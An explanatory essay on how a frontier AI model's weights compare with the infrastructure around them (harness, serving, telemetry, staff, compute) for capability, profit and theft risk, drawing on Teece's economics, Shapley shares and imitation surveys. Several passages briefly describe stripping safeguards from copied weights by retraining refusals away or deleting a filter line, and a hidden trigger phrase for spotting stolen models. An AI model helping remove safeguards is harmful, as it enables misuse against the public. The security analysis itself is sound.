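# Frontier AI weights and the infrastructure around them: which matters more for capability, profit and security?

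## What a copy of the weights contains and what it leaves out

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the code that specifies how those numbers are combined, they determine what the model produces from a given input. The weights are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. Some companies, including Meta, have published the weights of large models for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models over the internet.

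These companies also own data centres, software that lets a model act on a computer, private tests, and records of what their users do, none of which are in the file. People disagree about how much of the companies' capability and profit would pass to someone who had only the file. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company and set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, ranked by how capable an attacker the company could keep away from them. The economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, doubt that patents and secrecy will keep competitors out for long, and expect lasting advantage to come from complementary assets, meaning whatever else a firm needs to get value from an innovation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because RAND mainly worries that someone will abuse a stolen model, while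 the economists ask who will dominate a market.

### From training to output

Today's leading models are neural networks: layers of simple units, with connections running from each layer to the next. A unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds a further learned number called a bias, and puts the sum through a fixed "activation function" f:

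output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

"The weights" usually means all of a model's learned numbers, including its biases. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of these numbers, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. At two bytes per number, a common format, the Llama file is about 810 gigabytes. RAND estimated that frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, had reached terabytes in size by 2024.

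Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words, about four tokens to three words). At each point the model produces a probability for every possible next token. A loss function L measures the error, typically as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The training software then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, using the rule w ← w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

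Post-training turns the resulting "base model" into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward outputs that human raters prefer, and reward correct answers in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check them. Post-training changes the same numbers that pre-training set, so a copy of the finished weights carries the effects of both stages. These include any trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, although the holder of the copy can train that tendency away.

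Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Software turns the input into tokens, passes them through the model's layers, picks the next token from the resulting probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. The weights do not change during inference, so anything a developer learns from its users can enter them only through later training.

### One request through a deployed system

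GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and other software. The difference is easiest to see by following a single request. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) follows a programmer's request for Codex, the company's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

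The program on the programmer's machine is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. Before the model receives anything, the harness assembles instructions written for that model, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing instructions, the current folder and, at the end, the programmer's sentence. OpenAI's server then adds its own system message, puts the items in order and converts them to tokens.

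The serving stack, the hardware and software that run a model for many users at once, then runs the model on the bundle. The first output is often a request to use a tool, such as a command to display the README file. The harness runs the command on the programmer's machine, adds the result to the bundle and sends everything back. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it produces a closing message, and by then the main product is the edited file.

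Much of the engineering goes into limiting the computation this requires. Every round resends the whole conversation, so the server saves its earlier computation and reuses it, which works only if the earlier part of the prompt is unchanged. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, a separate service on OpenAI's servers condenses it.

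Many deployed systems also screen inputs and outputs for harmful content, and many developers collect telemetry, which records how people use a model and where it fails. Telemetry can be incomplete. OpenAI, for example, does not keep the data of customers who choose its "zero data retention" option.

| Part of the system | Its work in the request | In a copied weights file? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Takes the instruction and shows the result | No |
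| Harness | Builds the prompt, runs the tools, repeats the loop | No |
| Safety filters | Screen inputs and outputs | No, though trained refusals are in the file |
| Serving stack | Runs inference for many users and reuses earlier computation | No |
| Weights | Turn input tokens into probabilities for the next token | Yes |
| Logging | Records use and failures | No |

### What the file needs before it will run

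In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) list what each component of an AI model allows its holder to do. Their entry for trained weights begins "Alone, nothing". They write that anyone who also has the architecture can run or adapt the model at very low computing cost. They had smaller models in mind, with files usually below 256 gigabytes, and "very low" is too strong for a model of several terabytes. RAND lists the same two requirements for using the weights: the architecture and chips for inference.

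The architecture is probably the lesser obstacle. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it and many employees have to know it. A thief can also infer some of it from the weights file. In an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor noted that the file lists the size of each block of numbers, usually with a descriptive name, and that a thief could try the standard activation functions one by one. Another guessed that working out the rest could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the developer had built in. He added that Google's Gemma took a fair amount of effort to get working properly, even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from. These are forum estimates, and the range is too wide to be of much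 use. But two participants also thought that a thief who could reach the weights could very likely reach part of the code, so thieves would rarely have to reconstruct the architecture from the weights alone.

### What stays behind

A data centre can't be copied like a file, although anyone with money can rent chips. The knowledge of how to run a data centre is easier to steal. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a U.S. Department of Justice press release from January 2026, reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding on 14 counts for taking more than two thousand pages of Google's secrets. They covered the design of Google's chips and the software that connects thousands of them to train and serve large models. Ding had told investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The release does not list weights among the stolen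 secrets. Thieves evidently target infrastructure as well as weights, and an intruder with deep enough access may be able to take both the weights and the infrastructure secrets.

The harness is the most nearly public of the components outside the weights file. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex harness, and users can connect it to other companies' models. *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed*, by the newsletter writer rickhigh, reports that SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek also published harnesses in the summer of 2026. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made public about 500,000 lines of code from its own harness, Claude Code, but not the model weights (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

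A developer may also train a model to work with a particular harness. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* cites OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for the open-source Codex harness. Someone who stole those weights could download the harness for free, but would have to write substitutes for the services that OpenAI keeps on its servers, such as the one that condenses long conversations.

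Evaluation infrastructure is the tests, graders, test environments and staff a developer uses to measure a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the many published benchmarks, but a thief would have to steal the developer's private tests separately. Someone who only wants to use the model has little need for those tests. They matter more to someone who wants to improve it, because developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results are good enough.

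A stolen archive of telemetry would start to go out of date immediately. The owner keeps collecting new records and judgements from its users, and uses them to improve the current model or train the next. A thief would need a continuing stream of users to do the same. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that even companies that publish their own weights generally lack the feedback and interaction logs that closed developers have, because other people run the model where those companies can't observe its use.

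Running a finished model doesn't require its training data or training code, but building its successor does. Much of the data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so rivals can assemble something similar. The code is more closely held and includes settings that the developer found through expensive trial runs. Both are files that an intruder capable of stealing weights could also steal. The industry and government leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) seem to agree, as their fourth most important item was hardware protection for weights, code and data together while in use.

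A copy of the weights also leaves out the staff, some of whose knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down and newcomers usually learn it by working beside those who have it. Azoulay and colleagues describe choosing an architecture, repairing irregular data and tuning training runs as partly tacit skills. Some of this knowledge spreads when people change employers, and occasionally through documents. In 2022, for example, Meta published the logbooks of a large training run, which gave outsiders a rare view of how the work is done.

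Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he calls hastily written, that the weights reveal few of a developer's secrets beyond the architecture. He allows an exception if the developer trained the model on its internal documents, because a thief could then extract secrets by asking the model questions. A commenter on the post doubted that frontier models contain such material.

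### Published, leaked and stolen copies

How much a copy of the weights is worth to someone other than the developer depends on how they got it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer doesn't release the data or training code. They normally get the architecture too, and can pay a hosting company to run the model. Licences may set conditions, such as the Llama 2 licence, in which Meta barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer can stop distributing the weights but cannot recall the copies.

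The best-known leak is of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Meta had released the code but offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week after it began taking requests, someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. Azoulay and colleagues calculate that by the end of that year, 30 per cent of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. The leak was close to the best case for anyone holding a copy, because everything else they needed to run the model was already public.

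A thief who wants to keep his copy secret works without that community. He also risks exposure if he sells access. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase, then test any suspect service by typing in the phrase. Opportunities for theft grow with deployment. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, points out that inference spreads long-lived copies over rented chips, shared data centres and many locations.

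The value of a stolen copy also depends on whether the developer has made the model available to customers. Anyone can pay to use a released model, so a stolen copy mainly frees the holder from filters, monitoring and account bans. A copy of an unreleased model gives the holder a capability that no other outsider has. Banerjee considers copies of unreleased models the most valuable, provided the models speed up AI research. Companies do have unreleased models for a time. Days before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of an unlaunched model, Mythos, which it described as more capable than its top product line. Outsiders know little about how developers use models internally, so it is hard to judge how much advantage a stolen unreleased model would give at any moment.

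### Three questions, and who is asking

"Which matters more?" has no single answer, because a copy can serve quite different ends. It helps to ask three things separately.

To do a given task once, the holder needs the weights, the architecture, enough chips to run one copy of the model and, for longer tasks, a harness. The weights file supplies most of what is scarce among these requirements.

To run a profitable service at scale, someone with a copy of the weights needs many chips, a serving stack efficient enough to compete on price, and customers. Banerjee thinks a state such as Russia would fail to compete with OpenAI because it lacks the chips and economies of scale. Even if the stolen model were unreleased, he expects the owner would release its own version and undercut the thief.

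Someone with a copy of the weights can adapt that model, but the copy alone is not enough to keep up as the frontier moves. Keeping up requires either data, code, tests, staff and a great deal of computing power, or continued access to better models through theft or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

Holders differ in which of these they care about and what they already own. A criminal group may need only the single task. It has few chips but gains a lot from a model without safeguards, and removing them can be easy. Seger and colleagues report that deleting one line of code disables the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Retraining a model is harder and takes roughly the knowledge from a graduate course in machine learning, plus data and some computing power.

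A small firm with a legitimate business can build on published weights and rent the other things it needs, but using stolen weights would put it in legal danger. A cloud company already has the chips, the serving stack and the customers, so a good open-weight model may be the main thing it lacks for a profitable service. A rival developer already has nearly everything it needs, including its own model. Its gain from a copy depends on how far behind it is and whether it can learn from the model without being caught.

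States vary the most. Some have many chips and domestic AI companies they could give stolen weights to, and others have neither. A state may also not care about profit if it wants a few thousand copies of the model to work on surveillance, cyberattacks or its own AI research.

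## The economic theory of who profits from an innovation

Unlike a state that wants a model for its own use, a company that wants to sell access to one can't ignore the market, and inventing a product doesn't guarantee earning much from it. The economist David Teece published the standard explanation in a 1986 paper. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, argues that who profits depends mainly on how easily others can copy the innovation and on who controls the other assets that a seller needs.

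### Teece's framework

Appropriability is how far an innovator can stop others from copying the innovation. It is strong ("tight", in Teece's terms) when the technology is easy to protect, and weak ("loose") when protection is almost impossible. It depends partly on the law and partly on the kind of knowledge involved. Patents protect new chemicals and simple mechanical inventions fairly well, but rivals can get around many other patents at modest cost. A firm can rely on a trade secret only if it can sell the product while keeping the technology hidden, as Coca-Cola does with its syrup. Teece's example of the opposite extreme is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources, which anyone who reads it can apply. Written knowledge is easier to steal than tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words.

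A developer that sells access to a model over the internet lets millions of people use the weights without showing them to anyone, so secrecy can work well. But the weights are fully recorded in a file, and a single leak can expose all of them. Appropriability can therefore be strong one week and weak the next, as Meta found when LLaMA's weights leaked.

Teece sorts complementary assets by how much they and the innovation depend on each other. Generic assets serve many purposes. A running-shoe maker, for example, can use ordinary equipment for almost everything except the moulds for the soles. Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction, and cospecialised assets in both. When Mazda introduced the rotary engine, its cars needed specialised repair facilities, and those facilities needed Mazda's cars. Anyone can buy or rent a generic asset, but a supplier who builds something for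 a single innovation loses the investment if the deal falls through. Innovators therefore struggle to get such assets by contract and often have to own them.

| | Generic assets | Specialised or cospecialised assets |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong appropriability** | The innovator profits and can simply license the technology | The innovator usually profits, because it has time to build or buy the assets |
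| **Weak appropriability** | Imitators enter freely, the cheapest producers do best, and customers keep much of the gain | The owners of the assets profit, and the innovator does so only if it is one of them |

An innovator can profit without owning factories, as Universal Oil Products did by licensing the protected refining processes it developed to oil companies. Dow Chemical had no such protection for the rigid polyurethane foam it began making in the 1960s, and small firms with lower costs soon copied it. Teece thinks incumbents could conceivably take all the profit from an easily copied innovation if they have a complete monopoly over a specialised asset it needs.

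Complementary assets, such as factories and distribution, matter less while an industry is still experimenting with different designs. Once one design wins, firms compete on price, production grows, and these assets become decisive. Azoulay and colleagues think the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, may already be the winning design, though they allow that another architecture could replace it.

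EMI, a British company whose products ranged from records to electronics, had weak protection against copying and lacked the specialised assets it needed. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CT scanner, which produces cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than hospitals' usual equipment, so they needed training and servicing, which EMI could not provide and was slow to see as important. Competitors could also take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric (GE) and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the service operations and reputation that EMI lacked. GE began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and GE soon passed Technicare. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into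 a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries. GE later bought that business.

EMI's failure is an imperfect test of the theory. In 1977 the American government began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment, which severely cut the market just as competitors were arriving. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims, and it kept receiving royalties. Teece still blames the company's strategy, and thinks it could probably have found a partner such as Siemens to supply what it lacked. His opposite example is IBM's 1981 personal computer. Its technology was ordinary, but IBM's name secured space in shops and led other companies to write software for it.

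Even strong protection can leave an innovator with a small share of the profits. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, gives the example of Pilkington, which introduced the float process for making glass in 1959. By 1974 production costs were about 75 per cent lower than with the older method. Pilkington had strong patents but could not build plants all over the world by itself, so it licensed the process for 6 per cent of revenues. Teece expects inventors of any technology with uses in many industries to have the same difficulty, because no single firm can own the complements for every use. He names AI as one such technology.

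### Six assets around a generative model

Azoulay and colleagues applied the framework to generative AI in 2024. They doubted the value of patents because Google's researchers had published the transformer architecture and because patent offices work too slowly for the field. They thought secrecy and tacit skill gave the leading companies strong protection for the time being. But they expected knowledge to spread as engineers changed jobs, and they took the LLaMA leak as evidence that secrets are hard to keep. They therefore turned to complementary assets and discussed six of them.

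Computing power for training, or compute, has the clearest price. Meta planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $10 billion at retail prices, by the end of 2024. Even when Meta published its weights, it kept control of the chips and so of how it would train later versions. Running a model for users can cost more than training it. Azoulay and colleagues cite an informal estimate that each week of running ChatGPT might cost more than training GPT-4 did. Companies that own browsers or messaging apps can also make their own model the default in them.

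The asset they call safety and governance includes risk research, audits, and complaint handling. Companies that invest in it may more easily win over regulators and customers, and strict safety rules would favour those that already have the staff. They compare this to Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, after which the market for web services became more concentrated.

Benchmarks and metrics look like the weakest of the six barriers. Most of the examples that Azoulay and colleagues give, such as the image collection ImageNet and the language test GLUE, are public, so rivals can use them too. A developer's private tests are more likely to be a barrier.

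Non-public training data may become more important if courts decide that developers need licences for copyrighted text, because only rich companies could afford a broad collection. The last asset, data network effects, would arise if users' corrections improved a model and the improvement attracted more users. Azoulay and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether these effects would favour the companies with the most users.

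They expected these advantages to compound, because early success can bring in more of the money, data and users needed for the next model. A few large technology companies would control the main models, and newcomers would build applications on top of them, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, had already made a similar forecast, based largely on costs. Training is very expensive and each additional answer is cheap, so a company's average cost falls as it serves more people. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among the rest.

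Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged several ways they might be wrong. Cheaper ways to train and adapt models could make owning chips less important. The six assets also matter less in some fields than in others. In protein-structure prediction, where much of the training data is public and the users are experts, an academic group quickly followed DeepMind's AlphaFold. And the assets that eventually decide which companies lead the market might not exist yet. Even then, Azoulay and colleagues expected only a few companies to dominate, though perhaps different ones.

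They thought the best hope for a more open market was a "rogue" technology giant that published its models out of self-interest. Such a company could add outsiders' improvements to its own products at little cost. A standard free model could also help it sell related services, and openness might improve its reputation and attract researchers. They had Meta in mind and compared it with Google, whose free Android system let many manufacturers make smartphones but drew few companies into the market for phone operating systems. Similarly, a free model would not supply the chips and data needed to build a competing one, and it might discourage rivals by removing the profit from doing so. They also doubted that Meta would stay open if openness stopped serving its interests.

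### How the forecasts have fared

The market for AI inference is still concentrated, but less than it was. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. Over the same period, the combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95 per cent to 81 per cent. The study classes the market as moderately concentrated, which is correct under the older American antitrust threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so the market would still count as highly concentrated today.

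Azoulay and colleagues were right to expect an oligopoly, but its early leader has not kept its position. Newcomers have also been able to do more than build applications. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, went from nothing to 13 per cent of the market within 18 months. The natural monopoly that Vipra and Korinek thought likely at the frontier has not appeared so far.

These averages hide differences between uses. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models. Using OpenRouter's 2025 data, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) found that a few commercial providers dominated some fields, including programming, translation and legal work. *State of AI* (2026), also using OpenRouter's records, found that closed models were used mostly for expensive work and open ones for cheap, high-volume work.

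The doubts about Meta were justified. It introduced its Muse Spark model in 2026 without downloadable weights, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. But open models did not depend on one large company. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI once dominated the open-model ecosystem, and that the share held by developers outside the top 20 has since grown from 20 per cent to more than half. Alibaba's approach fits one of the motives that Azoulay and colleagues suggested, since it publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud.

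### When openness pays

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of a developer that chooses its openness and price together. Openness ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights.

The economic model has two periods. In the first, the developer sets a high or low fee and a level of openness, η₁. A second company, the deployer, then decides how much effort, Q₁, to put into turning the developer's AI model into a product. Usage is proportional to that effort, and the deployer pays the fee on each unit of use. In the second period, a rival developer offers another AI model at the low fee. The deployer chooses one of the two, adapts it, and sells the product again.

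Adapting the original model in the first period costs the deployer

cQ₁² / (1 + η₁),

where c is a constant. More openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the deployer does more of it and the developer collects more fees. The drawback comes in the second period. Public tools and information from the first developer also make the rival's model cheaper to adapt, by the same factor of 1 + η₁. Working in the first developer's favour is the deployer's experience with its model, which lowers the cost of staying by a factor of 1 + kQ₁. The number k measures how much the deployer learns that is useful only with that model.

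Both developers choose full openness in the second period, because no later competition remains to worry about. They also charge the same fee by then, so the deployer stays with the first developer if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

In other words, it stays if its experience is worth at least as much as the help that openness gives to the rival.

The paper's main result is that as learning becomes stronger, the best level of openness can first fall and then rise. One of its illustrations has a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, and c is 1. When k is below about 0.19, keeping the deployer isn't worth the cost, so the developer charges the high fee, opens fully and lets the deployer leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When k is between 0.19 and 0.24, the developer keeps the high fee but cuts openness, at first to about 0.3, to make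 switching less attractive (Defend). Above 0.24, it charges the low fee. The deployer then uses the model so much that its experience keeps it from switching, even with openness back above 1.1 (Dominate).

A law that requires full openness can therefore backfire. With k at 0.26, the developer would choose the low fee and an openness of about 1.4. If the law forces openness up to 1.5, the developer can no longer keep the deployer, so it switches to the high fee. The deployer's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1, and total welfare also falls. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap. In their illustration, it occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range they analyse. At lower values of k, the law does no harm or raises welfare. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

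Xu and colleagues suggest ways to estimate k but have not done so, so nobody can yet say which strategy applies to real companies. They also leave out differences in capability between the two models, a serious limitation at the frontier, where a better model may be reason enough to switch. A developer also has less control over the price once its weights are public. Alibaba can charge for hosting Qwen, but other hosts may charge less. The deployer's experience is probably the most useful idea for judging what a copy is worth. It gives the original developer an advantage that is in neither the weights file nor the data centre, although it also helps a rival that serves the same weights.

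### Dividing the value between weights and infrastructure

Suppose one company owns the weights of a leading model and another owns the infrastructure: chips, serving software and a customer base. In this invented example, the first company alone would make a yearly profit of $10 million from a small service on rented chips. The second alone would make $60 million by running an older model that is free to everyone. Together they would make $100 million.

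Adding the weights to the infrastructure raises profit from 60 to 100, a gain of 40. Adding the infrastructure to the weights raises it from 10 to 100, a gain of 90. The two companies can't both receive the full amount they add, because 40 and 90 come to more than 100. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for such cases, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every possible order of joining. The weights add 10 if they come first and 40 if they come second, so their owner gets 25. The infrastructure adds 60 if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, so its owner gets 75.

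Writing v for what each asset earns alone or together, the rule is

share of weights = ½ [v(weights) + v(both) − v(infrastructure)].

The difference between the two shares is v(weights) − v(infrastructure), so whoever would earn more without the other gets the larger share, whatever the total. Now suppose that the free model is much worse, so the infrastructure alone earns only 20, and that good hosting is easy to rent, so the weights alone earn 50. The total is still 100, but the weights' owner now gets 65 and the infrastructure's owner 35. The weights' share therefore rises as the gap between the best private model and the best free one widens, and falls as chips become scarce and hosting becomes harder to rent.

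Copying the weights also changes the split. In this example, the first set of figures still applies, but a third party has a perfect copy of the weights and is free to sell it. A second copy adds nothing for a company that already has one, and the two holders of the weights would still earn only 10 between them without the infrastructure. Shapley's rule now gives 10 to the original owner, 10 to the holder of the copy and 80 to the owner of the infrastructure. If the weights become public, the infrastructure's owner no longer has to pay anyone for them and keeps all 100.

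| Situation | Owner of weights | Owner of infrastructure | Holder of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good free model, infrastructure hard to replace | 25 | 75 | – |
| Poor free model, hosting easy to rent | 65 | 35 | – |
| First case, with one copy for sale | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| First case, with the weights public | 0 | 100 | – |

The weights are as useful in the last row as in the first, because without them the service would go back to the older model and earn 60. Their owner earns nothing in the last row because nobody needs to buy them from it. Infrastructure can also stop being scarce. If many companies can run the same public model equally well, they will compete on price, and customers will get most of the 100. This is Teece's case of weak appropriability with generic assets.

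Shapley's rule calculates an average, and real negotiations can end differently. The example also assumes that the holder of the copy can sell it. A thief who has to stay hidden may find no reputable buyer, in which case the owner keeps most of its 25. Stealing the file and publishing it therefore have quite different effects on profit.

### Earning from a model and being able to use it

Teece writes that his original paper was about how firms divide the gains from an innovation once it clearly has commercial value. Criminals or armies that use a copied model themselves don't have to divide any gains. They need no sales force or brand, and they can get what they want even if they are far less efficient than OpenAI.

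Some complementary assets matter for using an innovation as well as for profiting from it. Hospitals needed trained staff to use EMI's scanner, just as anyone with copied weights needs chips and software to run them. Of the six assets that Azoulay and colleagues list, compute and model serving are needed to use a model, although a single user needs much less of both than a public service does. Non-public data and user feedback matter mainly for building a successor, and someone who wants to misuse the model would rather do without the safety procedures.

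The difference is clearest in regulated professions. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) describe "accountability assets", such as records of evidence, review procedures and the signature of a responsible professional. They argue that Teece developed his framework mainly for assets that turn an invention into a product, whereas accountability assets make a model's output defensible afterwards. An accounting firm may well prefer an adequate model with an audit trail to a much better one without it. Accountability assets could therefore protect a company's income for years after its weights leaked, but they would not stop someone from using those weights to write malicious software.

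An asset that anyone can rent protects neither profit nor security. Teece gives the example of mobile phones, which are useless without a cellular network, but the network is open to every manufacturer and so gives none of them an edge. In *Going Headless?* (2026), Hydari and Muzaffar put compute in this class, but Azoulay and colleagues treat it as a barrier to competition. The disagreement is partly about quantity. Companies can easily rent enough chips to run one copy of a model, but few can assemble hundreds of thousands to train the next one.

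Supply also matters. Teece calls a complementary asset in fixed supply a "bottleneck", and expects control of it to decide who profits when an innovation is easy to copy. If cloud companies have no spare chips, or refuse to rent them to a particular customer, compute becomes a bottleneck for that customer even though others can still rent it. Teece noted in 2018 that bottlenecks move, so a ranking of weights and infrastructure that is correct today may be wrong in a few years.

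## Surveys and statistical studies of imitation and espionage

Teece argued mainly from individual cases, such as EMI's scanner. Other economists have asked hundreds of firms what it costs to copy an innovation and what stops rivals from doing so. Two more recent studies follow factories and industries that obtained foreign technology, in one case from an ally and in the other through spies. None of this research is about AI, but it gives figures for how much a copier gains and how long the gain lasts.

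### The cost and speed of imitation

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published an early attempt to measure the cost of imitation, using data from firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as creating it and took about 70 per cent as long, according to the summary in Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* (1984).

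These figures are high partly because Mansfield and his colleagues counted every cost up to the product's launch, including applied research, prototypes, factories and equipment, the start of manufacturing and marketing and, if there was a patent, inventing around it. They also considered only legal imitation. Someone who steals a weights file skips most of the research but still has to pay for the equivalent of the factory. The 65 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of using stolen weights, but it does suggest that an imitator who knows what a rival has made still faces large costs.

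Firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20 per cent for 23 of 33 products, but at least doubled it for six. Rivals imitated about 60 per cent of the patented products within four years. Industries whose products were cheap to imitate tended to be less concentrated, and Mansfield found this relationship surprisingly close.

Information about an innovation spreads faster than the innovation itself. In a 1985 survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew the details of a new product or process within about a year. A later study of citations, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, puts the most common delay between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations probably give longer delays because a firm can know how a rival's product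 works for years before it builds on that knowledge. An outsider who learns a model's architecture likewise has knowledge it has yet to build on, and still lacks the trained weights.

### What firms rely on for protection

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the Yale survey, a survey of 650 research managers in 130 industries on how well firms could protect the competitive advantage from an innovation. The managers rated each means of protection, including lead time (being first) and the learning curve (what a firm gains from experience), from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

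| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales or service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Secrecy protected processes better than products because a firm can keep a process inside its factory but has to hand a product to customers. A model that a developer serves over the internet is more like a process in this respect.

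Levin and colleagues also asked what it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to affect the market. For a major unpatented process, the median answer in 104 of 127 industries was between 51 and 100 per cent of the innovator's research and development cost. Duplicating such a process would take one to three years in most industries. For a typical unpatented product, the median answer was half the innovator's cost or less in 67 industries. In the median industry, respondents thought only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. Some complex products, including guided missiles, were very expensive to duplicate even though patents gave them little protection.

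The cost and time rivals needed to copy an innovation were almost unrelated to how well lead time and experience protected it. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and those that were stayed below 0.15. Levin and colleagues suggest that being first can be profitable even when rivals can duplicate an innovation fairly quickly and cheaply. This is some reason to doubt that a leak of weights would end a developer's profits, although the survey did not ask respondents to consider a perfect copy.

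Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) updated this work in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, using the Carnegie Mellon survey they ran in 1994. They analysed 1,165 of the 1,478 replies they received from research laboratories. They replaced the seven-point rating with a more concrete measure, the percentage of a laboratory's innovations for which each means of protection had been effective. For products, secrecy and lead time each scored just over 50 per cent and patents came last. For processes, secrecy came first and patents again came last.

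The biggest change since the Yale survey was in secrecy. Cohen and colleagues could match 33 industries across the two surveys. Secrecy was not among the top two means of protecting products in any of them in the Yale survey, but by 1994 it was in the top two in 24. They did not know why, though one manager they interviewed said that secrecy is cheap.

They also looked at which means of protection tended to go together. Lead time went with sales, service and manufacturing capabilities, which fits Teece's argument about complementary assets. Secrecy usually formed a group of its own. On this evidence, a developer whose weights leaked could lose the protection of secrecy but keep most of its other protections. In the Yale survey, however, Levin and colleagues found that secrecy, lead time and experience were closely linked for processes, so losing a secret might also shorten the owner's lead.

 

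Both surveys record managers' opinions about profit. The Yale sample included only publicly traded companies, so it left out most start-ups. The Carnegie Mellon percentages count all innovations equally, whatever their value, so a firm might protect only a tenth of its innovations by secrecy and still earn most of its money from that tenth.

### Soviet machinery in Chinese steel plants

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build the "156 Projects", groups of large plants in heavy industry. Each plant was to receive modern Soviet machinery and, separately, about three years of training from Soviet experts. In July 1960, as relations broke down, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses this interruption to separate the value of the machines from that of knowing how to run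 them. Of 304 steel plants, 98 had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment.

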